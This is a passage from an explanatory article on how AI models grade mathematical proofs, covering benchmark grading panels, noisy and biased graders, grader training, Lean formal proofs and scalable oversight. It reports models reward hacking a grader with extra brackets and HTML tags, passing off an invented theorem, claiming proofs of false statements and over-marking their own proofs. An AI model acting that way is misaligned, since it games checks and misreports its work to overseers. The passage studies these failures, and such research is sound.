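A few months later, Anthropic used a similar panel to mark its own model's proofs. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, reports Opus 5's results on the IMO of 15 and 16 July 2026. The model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems. A model drafted the marking schemes, and Anthropic checked them against published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then marked each solution separately, and it counted as correct only if all three judged it correct.

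The panel accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts also marked the first solution to each problem in the packet and gave all six full marks. Anthropic reports a score of 42 out of 42, against a gold-medal threshold of 29.

Choosing the six solutions in advance prevented Anthropic from showing the experts only the best ones. But the check is weaker evidence about the other 18. If only one of the 24 solutions had been flawed, the experts would have had a three-in-four chance of not seeing it. If one solution to every problem had been flawed, they would have had about an 18% chance of seeing none of the flawed ones.

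The choice of graders is also a reason for some caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the two lenient members of MathArena's jury, and the strict one, GPT-5.4, was not on Anthropic's panel. Two of the panel's three graders were Anthropic models judging an Anthropic model. Requiring a unanimous verdict protects against one lenient grader, but not against an error that all three miss.

The results also don't show how well the panel detects wrong proofs, since a panel that accepted everything would have reached the same verdicts. A grader's leniency is barely visible when the proofs are nearly perfect. For example, Gemini's total for GPT-5.4's USAMO proofs was exactly right, but its totals for the other two models were far too high.

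For research mathematics, some organisers still use human markers. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems, brought thirty experts to Carnegie Mellon University for two days in October to mark anonymised solutions from five systems. They assessed correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly, but the experts found the citations adequate in only four of its solutions.

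## What grading errors mean for benchmarks, training and the supervision of AI

Model graders still make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on how the grades are used. A grader accurate enough to rank two models may still be unreliable at judging whether a particular proof is correct.

### Noisy graders and biased graders

*Beyond Benchmarks* distinguishes noisy graders, whose mistakes do not depend on which model wrote the proof, from biased graders, which systematically favour some models. MathArena's team considers bias the more serious fault in a benchmark, because a noisy grader that does better than guessing still ranks models correctly on average.

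Suppose that model A proves 60% of the problems and model B proves 50%, and that a grader misjudges 20% of each model's proofs, correct and incorrect alike. It accepts 80% of A's correct proofs and 20% of its incorrect ones, so A scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56%. By the same calculation, B scores 50%. A's lead shrinks from ten points to six, and distinguishing it from chance would take nearly three times as many proofs.

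Now suppose that A proves 52% and B proves 50%. This time the grader makes no mistakes on A's proofs but accepts one in ten of B's wrong ones, perhaps because B writes more clearly. B's score rises to 55%, which wrongly puts it ahead of A, even though 97.5% of the grader's verdicts are correct if both models wrote the same number of proofs.

Both problems appeared in the 2025 olympiad experiment. When o3-mini graded, good and bad sets of proofs got similar totals, which looks like the compression that noise causes. The extra credit that o4-mini gave OpenAI's models looks like bias. It was roughly five points out of 42, which could put an OpenAI model ahead of a slightly better rival.

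Bias can also enter through the choice of problems. In *QEDBench*, the test on university proofs, Llama 4 Maverick inflated scores in combinatorics by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 too harsh, apparently because they penalised routine steps that the experts accepted. A model whose weak proofs were mostly in combinatorics would gain from a grader that was lenient in that subject, even if the grader had no preference for the model's style.

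MathArena's argument applies only to rankings. A claim that a model solves 98% of an olympiad also depends on the grader's accuracy.

### A test that avoids judging proofs

MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark makes grading easier. Its team takes a result from the summary of a recent research paper and changes it so that it contradicts the original, for example by reversing an implication. The team then tells the model, "Try to prove the following statement."

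If the paper is right, any proof of the altered statement must be wrong, so the grader only has to decide whether the model claimed to have proved it and doesn't have to find the error. A model gets full credit for pointing out that the statement is false or for admitting that it can't prove it. It usually gets half credit for changing the statement without saying so and proving the new version. MathArena's team checked the grader's verdicts by hand and found them almost perfectly accurate.

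GPT-5.5 scored 72%, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the 2026 olympiad, so even a model that writes excellent proofs of true statements will often claim to prove false ones.

The wording of the request encourages this behaviour, so MathArena's team also asked models to decide whether the original and altered statements were true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 81% of the true statements and 61% of the false ones. The tendency to accept whatever looks like a theorem was weaker but still there.

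### Choosing the best of several proofs

An inaccurate grader can still be useful for best-of-n selection, which means picking the best of several attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems and then choose one proof per problem. Experts marked all 480 proofs without seeing o4-mini's list of possible flaws.

A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. Choosing the proof that o4-mini rated highest, either by labelling each one correct or incorrect or by marking it from 0 to 7, raised accuracy to 36%. Accuracy reached 47% when o4-mini instead compared the proofs in pairs and ranked them by their results. On a larger set of 134 problems, the ranking method improved accuracy by 17 percentage points.

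Pairwise comparison probably helps because some of a grader's leniency cancels out. A grader that gives every proof two undeserved points will still rank the better of two proofs higher.

Ma and colleagues got good results from ordinary marks by giving the grader more information. The model o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025 and then graded them. When o3 could only accept or reject each proof, experts gave the chosen proofs an average of 2.48 points out of seven. The average was 4.14 when o3 marked each proof five times, using a marking scheme and a reference solution, and the choice was based on the median mark. Always choosing the proof that experts rated highest would have given 4.62.

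In this experiment, grading with a marking scheme also beat pairwise comparison. The graders in the Open Proof Corpus had no marking scheme, which may explain why pairwise comparison did better there.

Selection can't help when every attempt is wrong. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) report that only 14 of those 29 problems had even one proof worth six points or more. Adding candidates also raises the chance that one of them contains an error the grader will miss. Some of the comparison methods that Ma and colleagues tried did worse as the number of candidates grew towards 16.

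### Training graders on expert labels

Training on expert labels can make a small grader much more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues trained R1-Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single good graphics card, by rewarding it whenever its verdict matched an expert's. Its single-pass grading accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, the same as o4-mini's. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs, which probably inflates the result. On proofs from other sources, the trained grader was less accurate, though still better than before training.

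Some of this accuracy may come from shortcuts. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues trained a very simple classifier, far too small to follow a proof, on the same corpus. It got 75% of the test verdicts right, compared with 64% for rejecting every proof. They point to two patterns it could have used. Models usually got geometry problems wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tended to separate sections with a row of hyphens.

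The same team trained a larger grader, Qwen3-30B, on the expert labels and tested it on 204 proofs from the 2025 olympiads and a university contest. Before training, it accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Training raised that share to 54%. A stricter prompt did just as well without training, raising the share to 58%.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues also tested the grader on problems with a numerical answer, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose from 60% before training to 63% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. They suspect that the grader had mainly learned to be stricter and to notice missing justifications, and had become little better at following the mathematics.

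### When the grader's mark becomes the reward

A common form of reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at the same problem and favours those with above-average marks. A grader that adds the same amount to every mark does no harm, since the average rises too. Leniency towards a particular kind of mistake is more dangerous because it raises the marks of attempts containing that mistake relative to the others.

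Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. All eight are wrong, but one fills a gap in the proof with an invented theorem, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with its "Fair Partition Lemma", and the grader accepts it. That attempt gets a mark of 1 and the other seven get 0, so training reinforces only the attempt with the invented theorem. Repeated over thousands of hard problems, this would teach the model to write errors that the grader doesn't detect.

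*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports measurements of this effect on easier material. A model was trained on school-level word problems with a small language model as the only grader. The grader's marks rose sharply, while the share of correct answers on a separate test peaked early. The model had learned to fool the grader by adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. Limiting how far the model could drift from its starting point largely prevented this.

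The researchers could see the problem because a program can check the answers to school exercises. In proof training, rising marks would look like progress until an expert read the proofs. Testing the grader beforehand may not be enough. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that a grader's accuracy before training was a poor guide to whether a model would learn to exploit it.

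The best evidence that proof training can work comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a grader on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader could earn full reward for the right mark even if the flaws it listed did not exist. They closed this loophole with a second grader that checked whether the flaws were real.

They then used the grader's marks to train a model to write proofs. The model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for identifying a mistake than for wrongly calling the proof correct. As the model's proofs improved, the team retrained the grader on new proofs that were hard to judge.

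Experts marked the finished system's solutions to past contests. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The experts' marks did not depend on the grader used in training, so the model had learned more than how to get high marks from that grader.

### Is checking easier than proving?

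Hopes for scalable oversight depend largely on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. A mathematician can spend years finding a proof that another can read in a day. If checking is also easier for AI systems, people could use a trusted model to check the work of a more capable one.

Petrov and colleagues draw no conclusion about oversight from their grading experiment. Shao and colleagues note that people can find flaws in a proof without knowing the solution, and argue that models can learn to do the same. *QEDBench* concludes that checking proofs has replaced generating them as the bottleneck, and opposes using model graders for important decisions in education without expert oversight.

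For the argument to work, a grader must be able to judge proofs that it could not have written. The 2025 graders failed at this even when given a correct solution. Newer graders do better but still depend heavily on such help. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model they compared scored below 0.70. Without those two documents, which somebody supervising new work would not have, the best model reached only 0.53.

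DeepSeek's grader is a counterexample because it used only general guidelines. On the hardest contest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks. Whenever it achieved this, the experts also considered the problem fully solved.

A grader's mistakes must also differ from those of the proof's author, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many on average, but its grades for o3's proofs were almost exactly right. o3 graded its own proofs slightly too harshly. *QEDBench* found almost no favouritism between models from the same company after allowing for proof quality and each grader's general strictness.

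Even graders that don't favour themselves can share blind spots. When Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues averaged the marks of different graders to choose among proofs, the average was generally no better than the best single grader. Shao and colleagues found that an early version of their model marked its own proofs correct when a separate grader easily found flaws in them. Training largely fixed this, and the final system used one model to both write and check its proofs.

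A grader also has to stay accurate during training, and DeepSeek's method of retraining it needs reliable new labels. In the last two rounds, automated graders produced all of these labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment when they checked. But by then people were supervising the process through spot checks, which work only while experts can still recognise a wrong label.

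### When correct proofs are rare

The last requirement is that graders remain reliable on harder work. Even if a grader is just as accurate there, a larger share of the proofs it accepts can be wrong, because fewer of the proofs it grades are correct.

GPT-5 judged proofs in the Open Proof Corpus with 89.3% accuracy. Assuming it is equally likely to be wrong about correct and incorrect proofs, the table shows how it would grade 1,000 proofs if 36% were correct, as in that test, and if only 5% were.

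| | 36% correct | 5% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 321 | 45 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 68 | 102 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are wrong | 18% | 69% |

Most of the proofs that the grader accepts would be correct on the easier problems but wrong on the harder ones, even though the grader is equally accurate on both.

If a second grader's mistakes were independent of the first's, accepting only proofs that both passed would cut the share of accepted proofs that are wrong from 69% to about 21%. The share would stay at 69% if both graders missed the same errors.

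The assumption of equal error rates is probably too favorable to the graders. In *QEDBench*, GPT-5.2 Pro, the grader that matched the experts best overall, accepted 38% of the flawed proofs. Its overall pass rate implies that it rejected about 9% of the good ones. If a grader with those error rates graded a set in which 5% of the proofs were correct, about 89% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

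That figure illustrates a risk but is not a forecast. *QEDBench* counts any proof scoring below 0.9 out of 1 as flawed, which includes many near misses, and failed attempts at very hard problems might contain cruder errors that are easier to catch. Still, only 23% of the proofs that the untrained Qwen3-30B grader accepted were correct, so the problem does occur in practice.

*QEDBench* also tested whether more detailed instructions would help. GPT-5.2 Pro marked the same proofs again with a scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its marks and the experts' fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had not used the stricter scheme, so this mainly shows that the new instructions had little effect on the model's marks.

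Research mathematics is the least favourable setting for a model grader because the problems are hard and have no marking scheme or known solution. This helps explain why First Proof still paid experts to mark its entries in 2026.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The main alternative is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. Clear writing and confident claims do not affect the check, and a proof that relies on an invented theorem fails because nobody has proved that theorem.

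Formal proofs, however, are much harder to write. In a 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues on Putnam problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 83% in ordinary mathematical prose, while the best specialised Lean model they considered solved less than 19%.

MathArena's ArXivLean benchmark tests whether models can prove results from recent research papers in Lean. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best score, 17%, although it could give the right final answer to 74% of research-level questions. A single problem can require thousands of lines of Lean, and some involve mathematics that nobody had written in Lean before. Models could also make only 200 calls per attempt to tools such as the Lean checker and a search engine for existing theorems.

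Progress since then has been fast. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dates from 1991, along with a version of the proof in Lean.

Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem. If the formal version of Problem 5 from the 2025 olympiad required only a proof that every odd k fails, Lean would accept a solution to just the easy half of the problem.

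The ArXivLean team takes several precautions against this. GPT-5.4 translates each result into Lean, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations were not good enough. Both models must then agree that the translation is faithful, and a person reviews it. When a model submits a proof, the software restores the original statement in case the model has swapped it for an easier one. It also rejects proofs that add new assumptions or change the meaning of existing definitions.

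This leaves people with much less to check, often a few lines instead of a long argument. But deciding whether a formal statement matches an idea expressed in words still takes judgment, and ArXivLean relies on two model graders and a human reviewer for that step.
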